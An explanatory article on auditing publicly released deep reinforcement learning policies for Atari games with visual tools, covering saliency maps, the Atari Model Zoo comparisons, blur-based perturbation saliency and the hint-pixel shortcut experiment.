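# Auditing Released Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Visual Explanations

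## Trained policies, public releases and the tools for looking inside them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions. The network acts in a game or simulator and receives points for some outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that behaviour that earns more points becomes more frequent. Networks trained this way play video games and board games, make simulated robots walk and drive simulated cars. Developers publish many of these networks, and anyone with an ordinary computer can download one and watch it play. It is harder to find out what the network has learned, because its rules are encoded in the numbers set by training, and even a small network has more than a million of them. Researchers therefore inspect these networks through pictures, such as heat maps laid over the screen, recordings of play, synthetic images and displays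 of internal activity. Some of these pictures have helped researchers find real weaknesses, but others suggested plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong when someone changed the game to test them.

### From a frame of Pong to a move

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers, gives the standard definitions. At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The goal of training is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time. The agent's policy is the function that maps observations to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning that function is a neural network.

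Atari 2600 games have long been the field's standard test. In one of them, Pong, the emulator draws a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual preparation, in which software turns the frame grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it. The stack shows which way the ball is moving, which a single frame cannot. The observation is therefore a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. It differs from the state, which is the complete description of the game at that moment and is held in the console's 1,024 bits of memory.

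The block then passes through a small convolutional network that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. Its first layer slides 32 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, across the image in steps of four pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the brightness values under it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is called an activation. This layer produces 32 grids of 20 by 20 activations. A second layer with 64 filters of 4 by 4 reduces the grids to 9 by 9, and a third with 64 filters of 3 by 3 reduces them to 7 by 7. A layer of 512 units then combines all these activations, and a last layer has one output for each joystick action, six in Pong. The network has 1,687,206 weights and constants in total.

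In a deep Q-network (DQN), the six outputs are Q-values, each of which estimates the future reward of taking one action in the current state. If the output for "up" is 0.62, the output for "down" is 0.55 and the others are lower, the paddle goes up. Actor-critic methods instead output a probability for each action, plus a number for the value function, which estimates the future reward the network will collect from the current state by following its own policy.

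Q-learning, the method behind DQN, improves the estimates with a short rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that followed and $s'$ the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose the agent moved up when the estimated Q-value of that action was 0.62, no point was scored, and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 0.693, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to about 0.627. A DQN makes this update indirectly, by adjusting its weights so that its output moves towards the target.

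The rule has no term for balls or paddles, so a policy can rely on any pattern in those 28,224 brightness values that predicts reward. A high score therefore does not show what an agent learned. A score is an average return, normally from the same game the agent trained on. Two policies that make the same moves on the frames that come up in ordinary play earn the same score, even if they would act very differently on other frames. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) built such a case on purpose. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, and the brightness of these pixels gave away the move that a strong agent would most probably make. A policy can score well there by reading the hints and ignoring the game, and the score alone would not reveal this.

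Scores also depend on how people set up the comparison. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared four algorithms on the submarine game Seaquest. With the settings from the original publications, C51 scored far higher than the others. When all four used the same settings, which included making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action at random, IQN seemed to lead from early on. The score is therefore a weak guide even to which method is better, let alone to what the winning agent attends to.

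### What there is to download

A released policy is a trained policy whose makers have published its weights so that others can run and inspect it. The first large release for Atari came from Google on 27 August 2018, when Castro and Bellemare (2018) announced the Dopamine software in *Introducing a New Framework for Flexible and Reproducible Reinforcement Learning Research* and put its trained networks and logs online. Castro and colleagues had trained four agents (DQN, C51, IQN and a simplified Rainbow) five times on each of 60 games, for 1,200 runs in total. Such and colleagues encountered two drawbacks for auditors when they imported some of these networks into their own collection, the Atari Model Zoo. Only the final network of each run was available, so nobody could examine how a policy had developed, and extracting a network from its original software to visualise it took considerable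 work. Google has since moved Dopamine to a different numerical library, JAX, and the code for the original agents is now legacy code.

The security company Bitdefender released the fullest record of training. Its undated release, *pretrained atari agents*, offers over 25,000 agents on up to 60 games. That figure counts 51 snapshots from each training run, and the company's list of algorithms, games and repetitions works out to 500 runs. Only ten of the 51 snapshots come from the first half of training. Bitdefender spent about two months making them on 20 to 40 graphics processors, and says pretrained agents for the Atari benchmark are otherwise hard to find.

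DLR-RM's *RL Baselines3 Zoo* (2020), which accompanies the training library Stable-Baselines3, is probably the best organised collection in current use. According to its mid-2025 project description, it has more than 200 trained agents. Forty of them play Atari, with four algorithms for each of ten games. The rest balance poles, land spacecraft, walk simulated robots or find keys in grid mazes. Copies of these agents are on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for sharing models, where Hugging Face gives the number as "+150". Both counts are round figures, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

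Anyone can upload an agent to the Hub with one command, so it holds both careful baselines and first attempts. CleanRL, a project known for putting each algorithm in a single file, also publishes there. Its *Model Zoo* still describes support for saving and loading models as experimental and covers four algorithms, including DQN and C51. CleanRL's page on the Hub lists Pong and Breakout agents alongside language models of up to seven billion weights, without a separate total for the agents. Smaller releases accompany individual papers. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for teams of simulated robots that play football or wrestle, has policies on the Hub from several stages of its training curriculum so that others can see how the skills develop.

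Some trained policies are still hard to obtain or run. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a comparison of automatic testing methods, used a standard open-source agent for a two-legged walking task but had to run it on old versions of the supporting software. For a driving simulator, it used a substitute agent because those from earlier studies could not be obtained.

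The download folder for one Pong agent, CleanRL's *PongNoFrameskip-v4-dqn_atari_jax-seed1*, contains videos, a description, the training script, a log and a weights file of 6.75 megabytes. At four bytes each, 1,687,206 numbers take up that much space, so the file contains the network described above and almost nothing else. The corresponding folder from Stable-Baselines3, *ppo-PongNoFrameskip-v4*, has a compressed archive and a few settings files. Hugging Face generally promises that a model of this kind will come with a card giving a description and the training configuration, tags for searching, evaluation results, and a video of the agent in action.

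None of the four covers how the agent behaves when the game differs from the one it trained on, which is what an auditor most wants to know. Earlier snapshots are usually missing too, as are runs with other random seeds. DLR-RM cautions that each score in its collection comes from a single run. A second run with another seed starts from different random weights and produces another policy, which may or may not share the first one's faults. If an auditor finds a weakness in one downloaded Pong agent, it takes more agents to find out whether the weakness is common to the algorithm.

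### Four kinds of visual evidence

A visual audit inspects a trained policy through pictures or videos of its inputs, behaviour or internal activity to find out what the policy relies on and where it fails. The practice is about as old as deep reinforcement learning. Castro and colleagues traced it back to 2014 and described it as work through "focused interventions", usually with little interest in the score. They also noticed that the code rarely outlives the project that needed it, because it is a burden to maintain.

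A saliency map is an image that marks how much each part of a network's input affects its output, or how much of the output is attributed to that part. Each map covers one decision, the network's output for a single frame. People often combine the maps into a video, but each map is still a separate measurement.

Recordings show what an agent does, but not why. They are the only one of the four kinds of evidence that needs no access to the weights. They can mislead only through selection, since a few minutes of play may not include the rare situation that matters. Summaries are meant to address this problem. Saulières describes methods that select a set of critical states, or short sequences of states and actions, to give viewers an overview of what an agent can do. Such and colleagues arranged videos in a grid, with algorithms along one side and independent runs along the other, which makes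 it easy to see when several algorithms have learned the same habit.

A program can also generate an image that shows what one unit in the network responds to most strongly. It starts from some image and changes the pixels step by step to make the unit's activation as high as possible. The same kind of search can look for game situations in which an agent does badly. However, the search may end in an image that no game would ever produce.

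Finally, pictures of activations show what happens inside the network during play. Such and colleagues made films that show the activity of all units beside the running game. Another common display, t-SNE, places thousands of frames on a flat map, with frames the network represents similarly close together. Greydanus and colleagues object that these maps mean little to anyone who doesn't already know what an embedding is. A more basic problem is that a unit may become active whenever an enemy appears without influencing the next move.

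### How a saliency map gets its numbers

Most saliency methods use either gradients or perturbations. Gradient methods compute the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output $f$ would change if the pixel $x_i$ became very slightly brighter. Perturbation methods alter part of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes.

A policy with just two pixels is enough to show that the two can disagree. Let brightness run from 0 to 1 and let the network compute these Q-values:

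$$Q_{up} = \min(1,\ 5x_1) + 0.5\,x_2 \qquad Q_{down} = 0.9 + 0.5\,x_2$$

On a frame with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, $Q_{up}$ is 1.2 and the other action's value is 1.1, so the agent moves up. The gradient of $Q_{up}$ is 0 with respect to pixel 1 and 0.5 with respect to pixel 2. The first gradient is 0 because $5x_1$ is far above the ceiling of 1, so making pixel 1 slightly brighter or darker doesn't change $Q_{up}$. The gradient map for $Q_{up}$ is therefore black at pixel 1 and lit at pixel 2.

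Blacking out the pixels one at a time reverses the ranking. $Q_{up}$ falls by 1.0 without pixel 1, from 1.2 to 0.2, and by 0.2 without pixel 2, from 1.2 to 1.0. Pixel 1 now looks five times as important, but that result depends on the choice of black. Using mid-grey (0.5) instead flips the ranking again, even though the network is unchanged. Pixel 1 stays above its ceiling, so replacing it has no effect on $Q_{up}$, while replacing pixel 2 changes $Q_{up}$ by 0.05.

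Pixel 2 doesn't affect the agent's choice at any brightness, because it adds the same amount to both Q-values. The choice depends only on pixel 1. With pixel 1 blacked out, "down" has a Q-value of 1.1 and "up" has 0.2, so the agent moves down. The gradient map correctly shows how tiny changes in the pixels affect one Q-value, but it doesn't show why the agent moved up.

Greydanus and colleagues grant that gradients are quick to compute and have a clear mathematical meaning. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel. But they object that a step in the direction of the gradient usually leads to an image unlike anything in the game, so the map shows sensitivity to changes that never happen. Perturbations can be kept closer to changes a viewer understands, such as making the ball hard to see, but they take more computation. On the 80 by 80 images that Greydanus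 and colleagues used, centring a perturbation on every pixel would take 6,400 runs of the network for a single frame. They reduced this to 256 by scoring only every fifth pixel in each direction. They also blurred each region instead of covering it with a grey square, which would add four edges and a new shape that the network may react to.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients are two of many refinements. The first distributes an output backwards through the layers to the individual pixels, and the second adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Both would credit pixel 1 correctly here, at least if the path for integrated gradients starts from a black image. With either method, the auditor still has to specify which output the map explains and what that output is compared with.

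### From a picture to a finding

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what causes the network's output. In Atari games, an explanation can easily look plausible without being faithful. The screen shows only a few objects, and most of them matter to a human player, so a viewer can think of a sensible reason for almost any of them to be highlighted.

Researchers usually check faithfulness by intervention, deliberately changing the game, the image or the network to see what the agent then does. The image is the easiest to change. Such and colleagues added noise to the observations partly because changing an Atari game's rules would have meant programming in the assembly language of its 1970s processor. Changing the rules has since become easier. The HackAtari software used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) can alter a game's dynamics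 as well as its appearance by writing directly to the emulated console's memory.

Interventions of this kind often aim to expose a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is meant to test. The hint pixels are a pure example. A shortcut does no visible harm while the cue stays reliable, so it survives both training and ordinary evaluation. It shows up under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets later differ from those it was trained on. A drop in score after such a shift does not prove that the agent relied on a shortcut, because it may never have met anything like the new screen. A change that removes only one suspected cue is better evidence than a change to everything at once.

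It helps to know who trained the agent and whether the weights are public, since a second group can rerun the test on the same policy only if it has the weights. It also helps to know whether the weakness was first found in a picture, in ordinary play or in a changed environment, because researchers sometimes draw the saliency map after they already know about the weakness. The most important questions are what the picture showed, what people inferred from it, and what test they ran that did not rely on the picture. For the two-pixel policy, the gradient map showed a bright pixel 2, and the natural inference is that the agent moves up because of that pixel. However, the agent still moves up when pixel 2 is blacked out.

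## The Atari Model Zoo: comparing agents from seven algorithms

A fault in a downloaded agent may come from its random initial weights, the training algorithm or the game, and inspecting that agent alone will not show which. Such and colleagues built the Atari Model Zoo so that researchers could compare many agents.

The comparison covers seven algorithms from three families. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn Q-values. A2C and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable when it turns out better than expected. The other two are evolutionary algorithms, which search for good weights by trial and error. Evolution strategies (ES) tests 5,000 randomly altered copies of a network and moves the network's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. The genetic algorithm (GA) keeps the best 20 of 1,000 networks and mutates them to make the next 1,000.

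The public release seems to include only six of the seven algorithms. Uber's *Atari Zoo* code repository lists agents the team trained with four algorithms, plus DQN and Rainbow networks from Google's Dopamine release. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019) mentions IMPALA as an algorithm the team hoped to add.

### One network shape, many snapshots

Such and colleagues trained each of the algorithms they ran themselves on 55 games, at least three times per game from different random weights, for a total of at least 660 training runs across the four algorithms in the release. They saved up to ten snapshots of each run: the untrained network, the network after one, two, four, six and ten hours, after 400 million and one billion game frames, on reaching human-level score, and at the end. Some runs have fewer snapshots because they were shorter, such as those of A2C, which trained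 for only 400 million frames.

The choice of snapshots matters because algorithms differ in speed and skill. Rainbow usually outscores DQN, so a difference between their final networks may reflect only a difference in ability. The human-level snapshots let a researcher compare two agents that play about equally well. DQN and Rainbow cannot be compared this way because Dopamine supplied only their final networks.

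All the agents also share the three convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN network and the same 84 by 84 grey input. If the networks had different depths, it would be unclear whether an odd-looking filter came from the training method or the extra layers. The networks do differ above the convolutional layers. A2C and IMPALA add an output for the value function, Ape-X splits its fully connected layer into two streams, and Rainbow outputs probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of DQN's single Q-value.

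Such and colleagues ran every saved network for 2,500 steps and stored the screens, the processed observations, the console's memory and the activations of the hidden layers. Researchers can therefore study the agents without running them, but only in the situations that came up during those steps.

### Submarines that never surface

The simplest tool in the package is the grid of gameplay videos. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish for points and has to surface occasionally for oxygen. In every run of A2C, ES and the GA (three each), the submarine dives to the bottom, shoots fish and stays there until the oxygen runs out. The DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X agents use more sophisticated strategies, and Ape-X repeatedly surfaces to refill its oxygen.

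This is a real weakness, and the researchers found it by watching ordinary play. From low scores alone, they would have known that something was wrong with the nine agents, but not that all nine had the same problem. If they had studied only one A2C agent, they could not have learned that the habit also appears under evolutionary training, which shares almost nothing with A2C except that both adjust the policy directly.

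Such and colleagues suggest that greedy searches over policies get stuck here, whereas learning the value of each action in each state avoids this. That is plausible, because surfacing takes time away from shooting and helps only later. But the two groups of algorithms also differ in other ways, including how much experience they train on and how they reuse it, and the researchers did not vary these one at a time. IMPALA, a second policy-gradient method, would have been a useful extra case, but neither account of the Seaquest runs mentions it. Each algorithm also had only three runs, and a habit that develops in half of all runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three.

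The nine networks differ more in their internal features than in how they play. Each first-layer filter connects directly to the pixels, so its weights can be drawn as a small picture for each of the four input frames. Filters from DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C sometimes resemble edge detectors, and their weights are strongest for the newest frame. Filters from ES and the GA are less regular and are not weighted toward the newest frame. Uber took this as a hint that the evolutionary methods learn fundamentally different representations, but noted that in Seaquest they settle on the same strategy as A2C. An auditor who grouped the agents by their filters alone would therefore have misjudged which ones play Seaquest alike.

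One outside check supports the finding of a preference for the newest frame. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin had earlier used information theory to identify eight games in which DQN relies on memory. When Such and colleagues ranked the games by DQN's ratio of old-frame to new-frame weights, six of those eight were in the top twelve. A random order would put about two there.

### A neuron that follows the submarine

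Such and colleagues found one interpretable unit by watching activation films, which show a network's activity beside the running game. As one of Uber's Ape-X agents played Seaquest, they noticed a bright spot in the third convolutional layer that followed the submarine, moving across a 7 by 7 grid of activations as the submarine moved across the screen. They call the unit a neuron, although it is strictly a filter that produces the whole grid. They found no such specialised unit in the ES and GA agents, whose activity seemed more spread out.

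Someone watching a film can easily see a match that isn't there, so the researchers checked the neuron with a second tool that finds the image patches that activate a filter most strongly. The software feeds the agent's recorded observations through the network and stores the filter's grid of activations for each one. It sorts these grids by their highest value and notes where that value occurred. It then uses the filters' sizes and steps to find the part of the screen that could have influenced that position, and cuts it out. The patches for this neuron did contain the submarine.

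These patches are large because a third-layer unit in this network receives input from 36 by 36 pixels, close to a fifth of the screen. A patch centred on the submarine therefore often has room for fish and bullets too. The search also returns only the strongest responses, of which Uber displayed six. Six good matches do not show how often the neuron fails to respond when the submarine is in view, or how strongly it responds to a fish of similar size. A stricter test would have counted missed submarines and false responses over the 2,500 stored steps, and the console's memory could have supplied the submarine's position.

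The patch search revealed two more readable filters in the first layer of a Rainbow agent that Google had trained. One always responds most strongly at the same place on the screen, and might give later layers a fixed reference point. The other responds to anything that flashes on and off. In Seaquest, both the submarine and its oxygen gauge can flash when oxygen is low, so the agent may use this filter to detect when it needs to surface. Such and colleagues did not test this. One test would be to edit the flashing out of the observations and check whether the agent still surfaces in time.

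### Mapping game states from the console's memory

Comparing strategies by eye gets tiring with dozens of videos, so researchers often summarise an agent's play with a t-SNE map. The method first turns distances between frames into a number $p_{ij}$ for each pair, which is high if frames $i$ and $j$ are close neighbours. It computes a matching number $q_{ij}$ from the positions of the two points on the map, then moves the points around to reduce the mismatch:

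$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The penalty is large when two close neighbours end up far apart on the map, and much smaller when two unrelated frames end up near each other. The map is therefore fairly good at keeping neighbours together, but the distance between two clusters means little.

The usual input to t-SNE is the activations of a network's last hidden layer. This doesn't work for comparing agents, because each network learns its own internal representation in training, so unit 200 in one network has no relation to unit 200 in another. Such and colleagues used the console's 1,024 bits of memory instead, because those bits mean the same thing whichever agent is playing. They compressed the bits to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then ran t-SNE for 3,000 iterations on all the agents'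 frames together.

On the Seaquest map, frames from A2C and ES largely overlap and frames from Ape-X lie elsewhere, which agrees with the videos. The overlap is probably more informative than the separation. Successive frames of one game are always similar, so each playthrough tends to form its own strand on the map, even if two agents follow the same strategy. Distances between memory states are also a crude measure of how different two situations are. For example, four bits change when a stored coordinate goes from 7 to 8, but only one changes when it goes from 8 to 9.

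As a third comparison, Such and colleagues trained a small network for each game to guess from a single greyscale frame which algorithm had been playing. In Seaquest it most often confused A2C, ES and the GA with one another. Over the 13 games they tried, the average F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five of the games. The algorithms do seem to play in recognisably different ways. However, they held back 20% of the frames for testing, and if those came from the same playthroughs as the training frames, the classifier may partly have recognised particular playthroughs rather than styles of play.

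### Images optimised to excite a neuron

All the tools so far depend on what happened to appear during play. Activation maximisation removes that limit by constructing an input from scratch. Such and colleagues began with four 84 by 84 frames of random noise and used *Lucid*, a library written for image classifiers, to change the pixels step by step so that a chosen unit's activation $a(x)$ would rise:

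$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big( a(x) - \lambda_1 \sum_{(i,j)} |x_i - x_j| - \lambda_2 \sum_i |x_i| \Big)$$

Here $x$ is the stack of frames and $\eta$ is the step size. The first sum runs over neighbouring pixels and penalises speckle, and the second pushes pixels towards zero if they contribute nothing. For most images the researchers left out both penalties and only shifted the image by a few random pixels between steps, so that the pattern had to work in slightly different positions. For some third-layer images they tuned the penalties by hand for clarity. Hand-tuning is reasonable for exploration, but it favours images in which the person tuning recognises something.

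Uber applied the method to the submarine neuron and got a screen tiled with blobs that resemble the submarine. When fed back into the network, the image excited the neuron across its whole grid, but the optimisation was designed to produce roughly that result. The blobs' resemblance to the submarine is better evidence, because the method had no access to recorded play. Uber argued that each of the three checks would be anecdotal alone but that together they justify some confidence. They do support the claim that the neuron detects the submarine, but none of them tests how the neuron affects the agent's moves. Setting its activations to zero during play would have tested that.

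The other images came from Google's DQN and Rainbow networks and varied in quality. The image for the first output of a Rainbow agent in Seaquest appears to contain a submarine and the seabed. Images that maximise or minimise DQN's Q-values show nothing recognisable. Rainbow's output is the probability of a particular low return, while DQN's is an estimate of the average return, so these images are not enough to conclude that Rainbow has learned clearer concepts.

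The contrast mostly disappears deeper inside the networks. First-layer images look like edge detectors for both agents. In Pong, third-layer images for both contain vertical lines that could be paddles and small shapes that could be balls. Such and colleagues caution that these "evocative appearances" need further checking. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, one of three Rainbow units seems to respond to the lanes. An auditor could not have interpreted one synthetic Seaquest image without the patch search, which used real screens to show that the unit responds most when the submarine nears the surface.

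### Noise on the screen

In the only experiment that changed what the agents saw while they played, Such and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the observations and recorded how far scores fell, averaged over three runs and 13 games. The algorithms that search directly for a policy lost a smaller share of their own best scores than the value-based ones did.

The value-based agents were better players to begin with, which makes the result hard to interpret. If one agent falls from 10,000 points to 5,000 and another from 1,000 to 800, the second has lost a smaller share of its score, but the first is still far ahead. A crude strategy may also need less information. An agent that keeps its submarine on the seabed and fires can probably play with a blurry screen, but few people would call that robustness. Such and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to repeat the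 test with the human-level snapshots.

They also added noise to the convolutional weights, which they could do for every agent because that part of the network has the same structure in all of them. They expected the evolutionary methods to tolerate this noise best, since those methods train by perturbing weights. A2C and IMPALA did better, although the researchers saw no indisputable trend.

Random noise degrades everything on the screen at once, so it cannot show which object an agent depends on. The survey does not test agents by moving an object, removing a single cue or changing a rule. It can establish that a habit recurs across runs and algorithms, as in Seaquest, but its explanations for the agents' behaviour remain hypotheses.

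### Later use

Uber proposed the zoo for research on understanding agents and for transfer learning, where training a network on one game helps it learn another faster. There is little sign that the zoo's networks were used for either purpose. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) cites the zoo. *Zoo-Tuning* (2021) transferred knowledge from a collection of Atari agents to three new games, but its networks have two convolutional layers, so the zoo's three-layer weights would not have fitted.

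A working zoo might have saved training time in a more recent study. Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026), in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, compared the activations of three kinds of agent with brain scans of 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro. The zoo offers two of the three, DQN and Ape-X, but the researchers trained their own, which took three days for DQN and eight for Ape-X. They used public weights only for the third, SEED. They may have had good reason to train their own, since their networks also took a signal marking the end of a game as input.

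Running the zoo today requires outdated software. Uber supports only versions of the TensorFlow library below 2.0. *Lucid* does not support TensorFlow 2 either, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists its code as archived, with the last change in February 2023. Uber's starter notebook uses Google's Colab, which has dropped TensorFlow 1, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*. By 2022 it was also unclear whether the weights were still available for download. Anyone who obtains them can try converting them to the exchange format ONNX, using an optional tool in Uber's package, and from there to a current library. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch library, could then produce the optimised images.

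## Blur-based saliency maps of Atari agents

Unlike the noise test in the Atari Model Zoo, the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues changes only one small region of the screen at a time, by blurring it. The resulting saliency map can therefore single out individual objects.

Greydanus and colleagues trained all their agents themselves, using A3C for all except those in the hint-pixel experiment. A3C is an actor-critic method that runs many copies of a game in parallel. Each agent receives one grey frame at a time instead of a stack of four. Four convolutional layers process the frame and pass the result to an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one step to the next, so the agent can still work out which way a ball is moving. The network outputs an estimate of the value function and a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns these logits into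 probabilities.

### Scoring a blurred region

Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$. The software first makes a copy of the whole frame with a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma_A = 3$, written $A(I_t, \sigma_A)$. It then mixes the copy with the original:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t + M(i,j) \odot \big(A(I_t, \sigma_A) - I_t\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a bell-shaped spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of five pixels. At the centre, the blurred copy replaces the original. The blurred copy makes up about 61% of the mixture five pixels away and about 14% ten pixels away, and the rest of the frame hardly changes.

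Next, the network runs on the altered frame, with its memory of earlier frames left as it was. If $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, the score of the region for the policy is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame altered. The value function $V$ gets a parallel score:

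$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

The software computes both scores at every fifth pixel, enlarges the grids to screen size, and draws policy scores in blue and value scores in red.

Suppose an agent with three actions has the logits (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), and blurring the ball changes them to (1.0, 1.0, −1.0). The differences are 1.0, −0.5 and 0, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.625. The probability of the first action falls from 79% to 47%, the same as the second, so the ball clearly matters to this decision.

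Blurs with quite different effects on the policy can produce the same score of 0.625. If the blur lowered all three logits by about 0.65, the probabilities would not change at all. If it instead raised the first logit by about 1.12, the agent would become more certain of the move it already favored. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, which makes the maps easier to read but not more faithful.

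In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) objected that the score adds up changes over all actions, so the map highlights regions irrelevant to the chosen one. Their alternative, SARFA, measures how much the blur reduces the chosen action's softmax probability, and lowers the score if the blur also changes the other actions' probabilities relative to each other. For the logits above, it gives 0.48 when the blur changes the decision and 0 when all three logits fall together. Puri and colleagues tried both methods on the agents Greydanus and colleagues released, and SARFA highlighted fewer regions. For the Atari games they compared example frames by eye, so the result shows that SARFA's maps are more focused, but not that they are more often right.

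Blurring a uniform patch leaves it unchanged, so the patch scores zero even if the agent relies on it being empty. Because most of the Pong court is uniform, highlights can appear almost nowhere except around the ball and the two paddles. The brightness of the colours is partly a display choice. In their published notebook, Greydanus and colleagues multiplied policy scores by 200 and value scores by 100 before drawing them, so a bright blue region does not necessarily matter more than a dim red one.

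### Readings of three strong agents

Greydanus and colleagues first examined agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout that had trained for 40 million frames and scored well above human baselines. They made saliency videos and noted whatever stood out. In a blog post, Greydanus wrote that the team had guessed each agent's strategy beforehand and that the videos contradicted all three guesses.

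The new explanations had no independent test either. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected claims that researchers had based on saliency maps. They listed eight from this work (four about Pong, three about Space Invaders and one about Breakout) and found no experiment that tested any of them.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the kill shot, it highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic, and that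 it had overfit to this particular opponent. They suspected this weakness because of the saliency maps, and argued that nobody could have found it by watching the agent play.

An agent can exploit a game in this way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that almost all Atari games respond identically to identical actions, and that agents that memorise a good sequence of actions and ignore the screen have reached state-of-the-art scores. However, the ball may be dark because the agent's memory already contains the ball's position and direction from earlier frames, in which case blurring one frame removes little information. An agent that tracked the ball carefully and could beat any opponent might produce the same map.

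Greydanus and colleagues called memory a major limitation of the technique. In a preliminary experiment, they shrank the memory vector by 1%, which affected the Pong and Breakout agents most just before the ball reached the paddle. They cautioned that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

The game version also affects whether an agent can succeed by memorising moves. The notebook runs the v0 version of Breakout. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the v0 version of Pong repeats the previous action 25% of the time and skips a varying number of frames between decisions. If the Pong agent trained on that version, a memorised sequence of moves would soon fail. The agent could still have overfit to the opponent's fixed rules, which could be tested directly by changing those rules and checking whether the kill shot still works. Other Pong agents have since failed on easier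 versions of the game, which makes overfitting more plausible here but does not test this agent.

The map after the kill shot is also hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues thought it made sense for the ball to stand out, because neither paddle could affect the outcome any more. That explanation fits the value function, which estimates whether a point is about to come. For the policy, however, the ball standing out means that it strongly affected the logits when the choice of action made no difference.

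In Space Invaders, the researchers could not tell from ordinary play whether the agent was aiming at individual aliens or spraying shots at dense groups. In the videos, the policy map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted it as the reward approached. The researchers concluded that the agent aims. This sequence is better evidence than a single bright spot, because an agent that sprayed its shots would not keep hitting the highlighted alien. But they described selected sequences and did not count how often the highlighted alien was the next one hit, which they could have done without changing the game. In their example, the value map also highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed, so its highlights do not always mark an expected reward.

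Strong Breakout agents often tunnel through the brick wall by repeatedly sending the ball at one part of it. The ball then bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected the saliency maps to highlight possible tunnel sites from early in the game. Instead, the value map was almost dark, then lit up 20 frames later at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for another 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. But the highlight was in the value map, and a nearly finished tunnel raises the expected score whether or not the agent is aiming at it.

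In *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the open-source toolkit xaitk-saliency, the developers reran the released Breakout agent. They found that holes in the wall strongly affected the value function, and inferred that the agent had learned to make holes to get the ball behind the bricks. Their maps show that others can reproduce the measurement, but they did not test the inference. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel in a game played by a different agent, the highlight did not reliably move with it.

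Greydanus and colleagues also made saliency maps of snapshots taken every ten million frames during training. The maps started out diffuse and became more concentrated, and half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming. The frames for these comparisons came from games played by the fully trained agents, so the early snapshots were responding to screens they might never have reached themselves. This could explain some of the diffuseness.

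### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents with a known shortcut, which they planted themselves. They added the hint pixels described earlier, one per action, and lit the pixel for the move that a strong "expert" agent preferred. They then used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train new networks to predict the expert's choice from these frames. They trained control networks the same way but with random hints, so these networks had to use the ball, the paddle and the other objects.

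Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents were scoring at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The agents with useful hints were sensitive to the hint pixels, while the controls were sensitive to the game. The researchers also surveyed 31 students to see whether non-experts could use the maps to spot the difference.

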